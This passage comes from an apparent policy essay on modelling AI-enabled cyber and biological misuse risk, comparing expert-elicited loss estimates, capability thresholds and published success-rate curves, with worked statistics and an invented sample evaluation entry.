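4. Choose indicators of a model's ability, such as benchmark results.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change at each level of the indicator.
6. Combine the answers into a range of annual losses.

In the last step, a computer picks a value for each factor from the range that an expert considers plausible, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The results show how likely different losses are, based on the experts' estimates.

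An invented example shows the basic calculation. Without AI, 100 crime groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. With AI, there are 120 groups and 25 attempts per group, 3% succeed, and each success costs $600,000. The expected annual losses are:

without AI: 100 × 20 × 0.02 × $500,000 = $20 million

with AI: 120 × 25 × 0.03 × $600,000 = $54 million

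No factor rises by more than half, but the losses are 2.7 times as high. Errors multiply in the same way. If all four estimates with AI are 1.5 times too high, the total is five times too high. If the errors are typically that large but independent, they partly cancel, and the total is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.25.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Its indicators were Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The paper compared a world without AI to one in which attackers had the best AI of October 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. It also considered AI that could solve everything in both.

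Expected losses were higher with 2025 AI than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and losses from amateur phishing had the largest relative increase. Losses were considerably higher still with AI that saturated both benchmarks. The factors behind the increases varied by scenario, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. More skilled attackers did not consistently gain more or less than amateurs.

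In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, estimated losses fell when attackers had the AI of 2025. Murray and colleagues suggest that AI tools might have got in the attackers' way, but they also point to a statistical cause. For quantities such as damage, they use a distribution with this mean:

mean = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

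Suppose the most likely damage is $2 million, the lowest is $1 million and the highest is $30 million. The mean, or expected loss, is $6.5 million. If the estimator for the AI case changes only the highest value, to $3 million, the mean drops by more than two-thirds, to $2 million, even though the estimate of the most likely damage is the same. Estimators did give narrower and more symmetrical ranges for the AI cases, so the two apparent falls are poor evidence that AI made these attacks less harmful.

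### Simulated experts

The estimates in that example came from an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine took part, and these nine estimated only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small businesses. That scenario alone required about 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers gave the model descriptions of five imaginary experts and asked it to answer as each of them. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

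In the ransomware scenario, the model's probability estimates were close to the human experts', differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the method multiplies three such quantities, halving each would cut the total to an eighth. In some cases, the experts' estimates of the increase in total losses were more than ten times as high as the model's.

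The people and the model also differed in how their uncertainty changed as the AI became more capable. Across nearly all nine scenarios, the range of plausible losses widened with capability. But in the one scenario with human estimates, people left more room for very large losses as the AI improved, while the model's uncertainty was lowest for the AI of 2025 and showed no clear trend. The human pattern makes more sense, because nobody had yet seen AI that saturated both benchmarks. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less harm from AI that could solve a harder task, even though the researchers had told them it could solve all the easier ones.

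Human experts made mistakes too. One gave an estimate with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently having overlooked the starting value. But five characters played by one model lack the human experts' different backgrounds and are likely to share the model's blind spots, so their close agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and think the results are more useful for setting priorities. Even a ranking of the nine scenarios needs care, because narrower ranges may have turned an increase into a decrease in two of them.

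### Who can use the model

The nine models assume that attackers can use all of an AI's dangerous abilities. Anterola and colleagues instead ask how much expected harm depends on how a developer releases its AI. They divide the estimated $500 billion a year in worldwide cybercrime losses (90% interval $100 billion to $1 trillion) among ten kinds of attack. They then estimate how many attempts AI would add to each kind and how often those attempts would succeed.

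For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, 10% more with it, and $4 million of damage per success. They take the success rate from Claude Mythos Preview's six completions in ten runs on AISI's practice network:

50,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion

The ten kinds of attack add up to $67.9 billion of extra harm a year if anyone can use such a model online. The researchers then multiply that total by an exposure factor for each way of releasing the model.

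| Who can use the model | Exposure factor | Extra harm per year | Range if cybercrime costs $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading the weights | 2 | $136 billion | $27–272 billion |
| Anyone online | 1 | $68 billion | $14–136 billion |
| Anyone online, with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39 billion | $8–79 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001–0.09 | $0.3 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
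| The developer's own staff | Near 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The $500 billion figure comes from outside research, and the six completions come from AISI. Anterola and colleagues chose almost everything else themselves, as they acknowledge. They set the values for the ten kinds of attack so that the harm would add up to $500 billion, and they have no measurements to support the exposure factors. The more than 200-fold difference between public access and vetted users is therefore an assumption about how well vetting works. Their calculation is more useful for working out how much exposure a given limit on harm would allow. To keep the extra harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access, and an auditor could ask for evidence that it had.

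The test result has little influence on the total. With GPT-5.5's two completions in ten, the extra harm would be $55.9 billion, and with no completions it would still be $49.9 billion. Most of the harm comes from mass attacks such as phishing, for which the calculation does not use the practice network. Across the wide interval around six in ten (26–88%), the total ranges only from about $58 billion to $76 billion. The outcome curve over models is therefore almost flat, and a limit of $1 billion would not separate a model that always fails the test from one that usually passes.

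The calculation may also leave out a large part of the harm, because it applies the higher success rate only to the extra attempts. For ransomware against large companies, the assumed success rate is 50% without AI and 60% for the extra attempts. If the existing 50,000 attempts also succeeded 60% of the time, that would add $20 billion, more than the $12 billion from the extra attempts. However, the researchers assume that AI does not help defenders. If AI helped them prevent three-quarters of the extra harm from mass attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

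A second estimate of the same success rate shows how uncertain it is. Anterola and colleagues get 8.4% instead of 60% when they multiply the chances of completing each stage of an attack, most of which they take from the ransomware scenario for small businesses. They leave the sevenfold gap as an open question. It may be partly because the practice network had no defenders. Using 8.4% would reduce the estimated extra harm from attacks on large companies, including data theft, from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

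Anterola and colleagues base their proposed safety trigger on a model's completion rate on the practice network, not on these dollar figures. They suggest that stronger safeguards should apply once that rate is distinguishable from zero, which they define as a lower confidence limit above zero. With the interval they use, a single completion is enough to meet this condition. For one completion in ten runs, the lower limit is about 0.25%.

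### Why biology has no number

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues set up the same calculation but decline to put numbers in it. Cybercrime leaves records of attempts and damage, so researchers can correct at least some bad guesses. But sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that there is no usable record for any of the three factors (attempts, success and harm). Experts can still give probabilities, but they can't test them against past attacks.

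Current tests cover only part of what an attack requires, and many measure written knowledge when an attacker also has to do practical work. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting the planning right and a one in 1,000 chance of completing everything else. An AI model that makes the planning perfect raises the overall chance of success from 0.05% to 0.1%. The rise would be much larger if AI also helped with the practical stages, but there are no agreed tests for some of those. The researchers found no test that covers the whole process, still separates strong models from weak ones, and has been validated by several companies.

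Trials by Anthropic come closest to covering the whole process. Participants' written protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. The second figure is just short of 2, the warning level the company had set in advance. Anthropic then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the company gave no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance.

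Murray and colleagues note that the absence of attacks sets an upper limit on the risk. But the limit is weak, because 30 years without an attack is consistent with a true rate of almost 10% a year. That record also covers a period when attackers mostly had no AI, or much weaker AI than today's.

The researchers seem right not to give a number, since a precise-looking figure would mostly reflect their own assumptions. They propose asking a broad panel of experts about each stage separately, which would at least show where the experts disagree.

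### Adding evidence as it arrives

Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks for estimating cyber risk. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, such as a model's ability, the attackers' skill and the success of an attack, joined by arrows showing which influence which. Each variable has a probability for each of its possible states, given the states of the variables that point to it. When someone enters new evidence about one variable, a program updates the probabilities of the others.

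The researchers suggest treating an expert's opinion as if it came from a small number of cases. Suppose an expert thinks that 30% of attacks of a certain kind succeed, and is about as confident as someone who has seen ten of them. That counts as three successes in ten. If investigators then record four successes in 40 real attempts, the combined estimate is:

(3 + 4) / (10 + 40) = 14%

At first the estimate depends mostly on the expert's opinion, but that opinion matters less as data accumulate. Evaluators could therefore publish an estimate now and correct it later without starting again.

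The nine cyber models are already simple Bayesian networks, in which each stage of an attack depends only on the stage before it and on the benchmark result. That is enough to calculate total losses, but not to work back from an observed attack to its likely causes. Jackson and colleagues want networks that can trace those causes and show which new AI ability or defence would change the risk most. They contrast their approach with Monte Carlo simulation, the repeated random drawing in the six-step method, which they say typically needs historical data. The nine models combine Bayesian networks with Monte Carlo simulation, using experts' ranges in place of historical data, so the choice of technique matters less than the quality of the input probabilities.

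A larger network needs more of those probabilities, and someone has to keep it up to date. Jackson and colleagues concede that there may be too little data to estimate all the probabilities in a complex network. They also warn that security companies, whose reports are a major source of figures on cybercrime, may exaggerate threats to increase demand for their products.

### Three objections to the estimates

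A figure like $67.9 billion looks much more precise than its inputs justify. Murray and colleagues reply that published numbers let experts find out exactly where they disagree, which is hard to do with words like "significant". This happened in their Cybench workshop, where numerical estimates revealed a disagreement that would have been hidden if everyone had just agreed on "some uplift". But this is an argument for publishing the individual estimates and the reasons behind them. A total published alone still looks too precise, and it doesn't show where experts disagree.

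Another common objection is that multiplying the chances of each stage assumes that the stages are independent. As with the steps on the practice network, it does not if each probability is conditional on success at the earlier stages, and Murray and colleagues ask their experts for probabilities of that kind. But this asks a lot of the experts. Imagine that half of all attackers are skilled and have a 90% chance at each of five stages, while the other half have a 10% chance. Averaged over all attackers, the chance at any one stage is 50%. An expert who used that figure five times would get 0.5^5, or 3%. The true chance of completing all five stages is:

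0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.1^5 ≈ 30%

Most attackers who pass the first stage are skilled, so the correct probability for the second stage is 82%, not 50%. An expert who forgets this will underestimate the risk tenfold. Anterola and colleagues admit that their cyber calculation ignores such links between stages. Evaluators could reduce this error by asking about skilled and unskilled attackers separately.

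The panels are also very small. Leaving out one expert from the Cybench workshop would change the 58% in the last row to between 54% and 63%, depending on which expert was left out. Murray and colleagues say that small panels are common in this kind of research because few leading specialists have the time, and that the field has no agreed minimum size. A larger panel would help only if its members came with different views and heard each other's arguments, which the two groups in the workshop did not.

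### Scoring the forecasts

The most serious weakness is the lack of outcomes to check predictions against, but it need not be permanent. Murray and colleagues point out that a prediction of a tenfold rise in damage would be easy to test against yearly figures. Jackson and colleagues propose testing Bayesian networks in a similar way, by entering what people knew before a new incident and checking whether the network predicted it.

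The simplest way to score a probability is the Brier score. For each case, one takes the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, and squares it. The average over all cases is the score, and lower is better. Suppose investigators observe 20 attempts at the malware step by groups with a model that saturates Cybench, and nine succeed. Group A's forecast of 72% would score

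(9 × 0.28² + 11 × 0.72²) / 20 ≈ 0.32

and Group B's 38% would score 0.25. Someone who had always said 50% would also score 0.25, so on these invented data Group B would beat Group A without showing much skill.

About a dozen representative attempts could be enough to choose between the two groups. If one group is exactly right, that many attempts would, on average, make the data 20 times as likely under its forecast as under the other's. Getting a representative sample is harder. Suppose Group B is right and 38% of attempts succeed, but victims report 60% of successful attempts and only 10% of failed ones. Then 79% of the reported attempts will be successes, and the data will seem to support Group A. As with births at 22 weeks, the result depends on which cases are counted. Incident reports would therefore need to include failed attempts and, where possible, the AI model the attacker used.

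Yearly totals are a weaker check unless the predicted change is very large. The extra $67.9 billion would raise a $500 billion total by 14%, which is far less than the uncertainty in that total. Forecasters would do better to predict narrower figures that someone already collects the same way each year, such as the share of investigated intrusions that end in a ransom demand. They should publish their predictions before the results are known and state which models and safeguards they assume.

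Ranges can be scored too. If an expert gives 90% intervals for many quantities, about 90% of the intervals should contain the true value. An expert whose intervals contain it only half the time is overconfident, and others can widen that expert's future intervals accordingly.

Forecasts of rare catastrophes can't be checked quickly against outcomes. If one expert puts the annual chance of a disaster at 1% and another at 5%, ten years without one are only 1.5 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second. The best available check is the experts' record on related questions that can be settled within months, such as how often the next model will complete a practice network. Cooke's method, one of the elicitation procedures that Jackson and colleagues list, gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. A bad record on practice networks is a reason to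 give an expert's estimates less weight, though a good record does not prove that the expert can predict a catastrophe.

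## Should evaluation reports publish curves, verdicts or both?

Companies have good reason to publish verdicts instead of estimates of catastrophic harm from AI, because nobody can yet check those estimates against outcomes. A company can promise to act when a model passes a certain test without first determining how likely a disaster is. Anterola and colleagues make this argument for the lowest of their proposed cyber cutoffs, which would be justified even if their dollar estimates of harm were wrong.

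### The case for verdicts

Verdicts matter most when a company has promised to respond to them in a particular way. In April 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.5 had reached its High level in cybersecurity and introduced safeguards and a programme of access for trusted users. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the same practice network, but Anthropic's policy required no particular response because it had no cyber threshold. Anthropic could still choose to restrict the model, but it had made no commitment to do so that outsiders could hold it to. Anterola and colleagues point out that a shared cutoff would have triggered safeguards at both companies.

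A cutoff on a fixed test is also easy to audit. The auditor checks that the company ran the agreed test with the agreed computing budget, and counts the successes. Auditing a probability of harm would require judging dozens of assumptions about attackers and victims, and two competent auditors could easily disagree.

Fixed cutoffs also hold up better under commercial pressure. Suppose that, a week before a planned release, a company estimates a 3% chance of serious misuse. If it has made no commitment, its managers can argue that 3% is acceptable, or that the true figure is nearer 1%. But if the company has promised to hold back any model that completes a certain test, it must keep the promise or break it in public.

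Supporters of curves can reply that few current thresholds work like this. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7 and "many models already" met its threshold for help with novel weapons, taken at face value. Anthropic considered that reading too literal, judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, and said it would probably change the wording. An auditor could not have checked this verdict by comparing test results with the threshold, because the verdict depended on what Anthropic had meant.

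Companies also write their own thresholds. Under SB 53, California can penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework but not for falling short of a shared standard, so a developer can easily keep a lenient threshold.

An auditor needs the score, the number of runs and the computing budget to check a verdict. A company that has prepared these figures for an auditor can usually publish them too.

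### The case for curves

A curve can show that models are approaching a cutoff before any of them reaches it. On The Last Ones, AISI's practice network, models completed more and more steps for months before one finished the attack. A government that received only verdicts would have read "not completed" every time until April 2026.

A curve serves readers who tolerate different levels of risk, because each can add a safeguard at the probability where the harm it is expected to prevent outweighs its drawbacks.

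Publishing estimates also lets analysts compare models built on different assumptions and, when the results differ, look for the assumption responsible. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts who expected the field to need several risk models instead of one. Models that produce different estimates may still support the same action. Suppose one puts expected losses at $40 million a year and another at $400 million, but both show that vetting users would prevent more of the loss than better monitoring would. Nobody should rely on either total, but a company has good reason to start with vetting.

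Results for earlier models help readers notice risk that builds up over several releases. Developers often judge a new model by how much risk it adds to what is already available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that this can produce a "boiling frog" effect, in which each increase looks small while the total keeps growing. If each of ten releases adds 10% to the existing risk, the risk ends up 2.6 times as high as it was at the start.

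Supporters of verdicts rightly point out that a probability by itself does not oblige anyone to act. In their paper on cyber thresholds, Jackson and colleagues argue that numbers are not enough, and that developers, evaluators and oversight bodies must agree on the points at which to halt development, restrict a model or spend more on safeguards.

Companies can also skew estimates in their own favour. Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different assessor estimate each stage of an attack, which makes it harder for anyone to manipulate the overall estimate. But this doesn't help if all the assessors err in the same direction. If five assessors each estimate the probability of one stage 20% too low, the product of their estimates is about 67% too low, because 0.8^5 is about 0.33.

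Even honest estimates may be too low, because analysts can model only some of the ways people might misuse AI. Workshop participants thought that many current methods therefore give a lower bound on the risk. If the modelled scenarios account for half the risk and a company reports 1.5% against a limit of 2%, the actual risk is 3%.

These objections apply mainly to estimates of harm in the world. Counting how often a model takes over a practice network leaves much less room for bias, if the company fixes the test and the number of runs beforehand. The case for publishing curves is therefore much stronger when evaluators can count outcomes than when experts must estimate them.

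### Using a risk limit to set a capability cutoff

Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024 that companies use a limit on risk to help set capability thresholds, and make most decisions by those thresholds. To get from the limit to the thresholds, companies need a risk model that links an AI model's abilities to harm.

An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a regulator will accept at most one successful attack on a hospital each year with the help of a certain AI model. Attackers try to use the model 200 times a year, and its safeguards let 10% of the attempts through. Against a real hospital, the model succeeds a quarter as often as it does on a practice network. If *q* is its success rate on the practice network, the expected number of successful attacks each year is

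200 × 0.10 × 0.25 × *q* = 5*q*

This reaches one when *q* is 20%, so the company could set its capability threshold there and then measure only *q* for each new model. But if the safeguards let through 40% of attempts, the threshold would fall to 5%. Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds without determining them, because the inputs are very uncertain. They suggest that crossing a risk threshold could lead a company to notify its board or run more tests, instead of automatically blocking a release.

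Starting from risk lets companies measure different dangers in the same unit. Without a shared unit, a company might unknowingly set a cyber threshold that allows one expected death a year and a biology threshold that allows a hundred. A limit on risk also leaves companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk estimates are unreliable and that setting a limit requires difficult value judgements, such as how to weigh lives against scientific progress. But they argue that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

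Later work has mostly built on this proposal and found that companies carry out only half of it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* objects that capability thresholds are not tied to specific harms, which makes it hard to tell whether a safeguard is proportionate. It also finds that developers often omit the safety margin that the EU's Code of Practice requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores OpenAI's framework 0% on whether it expresses its risk tolerance as a numerical probability multiplied by a numerical severity.

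The EU's Code lets companies express risk as either a verdict or a probability. They can use a word such as "moderate", a position in a table of likelihood and impact, or a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros.

Jackson and colleagues add that the right estimate depends on its purpose. A company deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs a cautious estimate near the upper end of the plausible range. If it is only deciding which safeguard to improve first, a rough estimate or a lower bound may be enough. A report that gives a single figure for both purposes will therefore be poorly suited to one of them.

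Koessler and colleagues' advice still seems right for decisions, since estimates of real harm remain unreliable. But they gave it before evaluators had measured success rates on whole simulated attacks. A company can now define a cyber threshold as a success rate, as in the hospital example, so the curve and the cutoff are on the same scale.

### What experts wanted in 2024

In autumn 2024, researchers from GovAI, the OECD and Oxford asked specialists in AI and policy what thresholds should look like. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 166 of the 379 people invited. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though not everyone answered every question.

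| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| Thresholds should account for uncertainty | 1.38 |
| Unreliable risk estimates make risk thresholds hard to use | 1.23 |
| The limits of model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to use | 1.21 |
| Companies should disclose publicly when they exceed a threshold | 0.81 |
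| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |

Participants strongly wanted verification, which favours fixed cutoffs, but they also wanted to account for uncertainty, which favours intervals. They were lukewarm about making thresholds numerical, and 32% neither agreed nor disagreed with the idea. It is hard to see how outsiders could verify a threshold made only of words, so some participants may have wanted verification without accepting the numbers it seems to require.

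Participants worried almost equally about measuring risk and measuring capabilities, which weakens the common argument that companies should rely on capability thresholds because capabilities are much easier to measure. Participants also agreed more strongly that risk thresholds should inform decisions about releasing a model (1.22) than that companies should use them to set capability thresholds (0.56), roughly the reverse of Koessler and colleagues' emphasis. However, they were evenly balanced on whether exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule (a mean of exactly zero).

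Participants from private companies were less supportive of tying capability thresholds to risk. Their mean score was −0.08, compared with 0.70 for other participants. This may be because such a link would constrain their employers.

The survey can't settle what reports should contain, because it had no questions about publishing outcome probabilities. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds were appropriate at all, and that they may have implied thresholds were. Participants also answered more than a year before any model completed The Last Ones.

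### Graded cutoffs and the lucky run

Anterola and colleagues propose several cutoffs for cyber ability instead of one. The lowest is a complete attack on The Last Ones. Higher ones cover finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, and then taking over well-protected networks without human help. Separate cutoffs make sense because these abilities don't advance together. In one outside analysis, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but its lead in finding them was less clear.

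The lowest cutoff is deliberately binary. A model reaches it if its rate of complete attacks is distinguishable from zero over a number of runs fixed in advance, with 100 million tokens per run. Anterola and colleagues give three reasons for not choosing a rate such as 5%. First, no model released before 2026 had completed the attack, so the first completions marked a real change. Second, companies could argue endlessly about whether 5% is the right number. Third, OpenAI and AISI had independently treated the first models that succeeded as significant.

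They recognise that one lucky run could then decide the result, which is why they require the lower limit of the exact 95% interval to be above zero. But a single success always meets this requirement. The lower limit, *L*, is the true success rate at which a result at least this good would occur 2.5% of the time. For one success in *n* runs,

1 − (1 − *L*)^*n* = 0.025, so *L* = 1 − 0.975^(1/*n*)

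If a model finishes the attack in only one run, the lower limit of the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 0.25% for ten runs and 0.0025% for 1,000 runs. The limit is above zero for any number of runs, because a model that can never finish the attack would not finish it once. One success therefore proves that the rate is not zero, but it does not show that the rate is high enough to matter.

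A rule that guards against luck has to compare the lower limit with a rate above zero. If the lower limit must exceed 5%, a model needs at least three successes in ten runs, or six in 40. The table gives the chance that models with different true success rates would meet each rule.

| True success rate | At least 1 in 10 | At least 3 in 10 | At least 1 in 40 | At least 6 in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
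| 1% | 10% | 0.01% | 33% | Under 0.001% |
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 87% | 1% |
| 20% | 89% | 32% | Over 99.9% | 84% |
| 60% | Over 99.9% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Under the one-success rule, more testing makes a weak model more likely to trigger safeguards. A developer that wanted to avoid them would ask for as few runs as possible, just as a company once had reason to run a small animal study. Requiring three successes in ten runs would make a weak model less likely to trigger safeguards by luck, but it would miss most models that succeed one time in five. Requiring six successes in 40 runs does well on both counts. A full run with Opus 4.6 cost $85, so 40 runs would cost about $3,400.

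For GPT-5.5, the lower limit is 2.5% using AISI's count of two completions in ten runs and 6.7% using its count of three. The verdict under the 5% rule would therefore have depended on a single disputed run.

Anterola and colleagues could reply that they wanted to avoid defending a number like 5%. They could then drop the confidence limit and let one verified completion trigger safeguards, which is reasonable if missing a dangerous model would be far worse than restricting a harmless one. A two-stage rule would keep most of this caution. One completion in ten runs would trigger temporary safeguards and 40 fresh runs, and the safeguards would become permanent if at least six of the fresh runs succeeded. A model with a true success rate of 1% would face temporary safeguards about one time in ten, and almost never permanent ones.

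A more cautious regulator could reverse the burden of proof and keep the temporary safeguards unless all 40 fresh runs failed. A model that succeeds 20% of the time would then almost always stay restricted, but so would a third of models that succeed 1% of the time. The choice between the rules depends on how harmful each mistake would be, and risk thresholds are meant for this kind of judgement.

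### Hazards of publication

Attackers could use published success rates to choose a model. Rates measured with safeguards on would help them most, because these show which model is least protected. For example, attackers might succeed in 1%, 2% and 9% of attempts with three different models. If they make 100 attempts with each, 12 of the 300 succeed. If they see the published rates and make all 300 attempts with the third model, 27 succeed.

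This is a serious drawback, but evaluators can reduce it by telling the developer first and publishing once the weakness is fixed. Results with safeguards off are less sensitive for models that people can use only through the developer's service, because attackers still face the safeguards. They are more sensitive for downloadable models, although attackers can already compare those models on public benchmarks or by trying them.

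Biology evaluations need more secrecy because stage-by-stage results, though useful to forecasters, could also show an attacker where a model is most useful. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, which gives some readers more detail than others. The public could receive the overall result, while regulators and outside reviewers see the results for each stage.

If companies can redact reports for safety, they may also use redaction to hide embarrassing results. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes research on early audits that developers called external even though they had chosen and paid the assessor, set the scope and in some cases could block bad results. A sensible rule would let a company redact methods but not outcomes, denominators or numbers of runs. An outside reviewer with access to the full report should state whether the redacted parts would make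 a reader more or less worried, as METR did for Anthropic's risk report.

Small probabilities are easy to overestimate or underestimate. If a model raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, a newspaper can say the risk doubled and the company can say it rose by a thousandth of a percentage point, and both are correct. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The period also matters, since a 1% risk each year amounts to almost 10% over a decade.

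Reports can prevent some of these errors by giving counts, as BAPM advises doctors to do when discussing the chance of survival. "Of 10,000 attempts, about 20 would succeed, and we expect 5,000 attempts a year" is harder to misread than "0.2%". Evaluators should also round their estimates, because a figure like 2.37% suggests more precision than a panel of seven experts can provide.

### A sample entry

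A report can give both a curve and a verdict in one entry, much as BAPM publishes survival by week and also sorts babies into risk bands. The invented entry below is for a new model, Z, and includes results for two earlier models.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The model takes over a practice network without human help, starting from inside it, with no defenders |
| Capability level | 152 on a cyber index |
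| Computing budget | 100 million tokens per run |
| Number of trials | 40 with safeguards off and 40 with safeguards on, fixed in advance |
| Success with safeguards off | 12 of 40, or 30% (95% interval 17–47%) |
| Success with safeguards on | 1 of 40, or 2.5% (0.1–13%) |
| Earlier models, safeguards off | X, at 131 on the index: 0 of 40 (0–9%). Y, at 143: 3 of 40, or 7.5% (2–20%) |
| Safeguards required if | The lower limit with safeguards off is above 5% |
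| Public release allowed if | The upper limit with safeguards on is below 10% |
| Verdict | Safeguards required, and not yet shown to be good enough for public release |

The 5% figure comes from the hospital example, in which the company expected one successful attack a year at a success rate of 20%. It set the trigger at a quarter of that rate because the estimate could easily be wrong. A real entry should include this reasoning so that readers can dispute the assumptions separately from the test results.

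Readers can check the verdict against the rest of the entry and see that Y was far from the trigger under the company's rule, although its success rate was probably already rising. The interval represents Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity", and the two conditions determine in advance how uncertainty affects the decision. Doubt about the model's ability counts against requiring safeguards, while doubt about the safeguards counts against release.

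Other readers can apply their own cutoffs. An insurer that accepts an upper limit of 15% would be satisfied with the safeguards. A government that wants the upper limit below 1% can tell that 40 runs are too few, because it would need at least 368 runs without a success.

The company could also test the safeguards further. If it ran 40 more trials and none succeeded, the total would be 1 of 80, the upper limit would fall to 6.8%, and the model would qualify for release. It would have to announce the number of extra trials beforehand, because a company that keeps testing until it gets the result it wants may get it by luck.

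Evaluators can already fill in much of this entry for cyberattacks. AISI publishes the outcome, the budget and the number of successes with safeguards off, and it has tested a series of models on the same network. But it has used about ten runs per model instead of 40, and its budgets have varied. Forty runs would cost only a few thousand dollars, so the cost of computing is not the obstacle. The capability level is harder to fill in, because existing indices mostly measure general ability.

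The results with safeguards on are largely missing. Developers publish how often their models refuse dangerous requests, but not how often an attacker who faces all the safeguards completes a whole attack. Anterola and colleagues list what an auditor would need to know for a model restricted to trusted users: how often identity checks admit the wrong people, how often monitoring misses misuse, how easily attackers can take over accounts, and how well the company protects the weights. They warn that some of these figures may not be public.

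Developers could set the trigger now, because that depends more on a decision than on data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each chosen to describe their thresholds in words.

For biology, most of the entry would be blank. Anterola and colleagues found no suitable test, so they describe what a future cutoff should measure but do not set one. That cutoff would depend on how much a model helps with the practical stages of an attack, since many models already do well on tests of written knowledge. For now, a company could cite the laboratory trial of novices with mid-2025 models. It should mark the other fields "not measured", so that readers know how much of its verdict rests on judgement.
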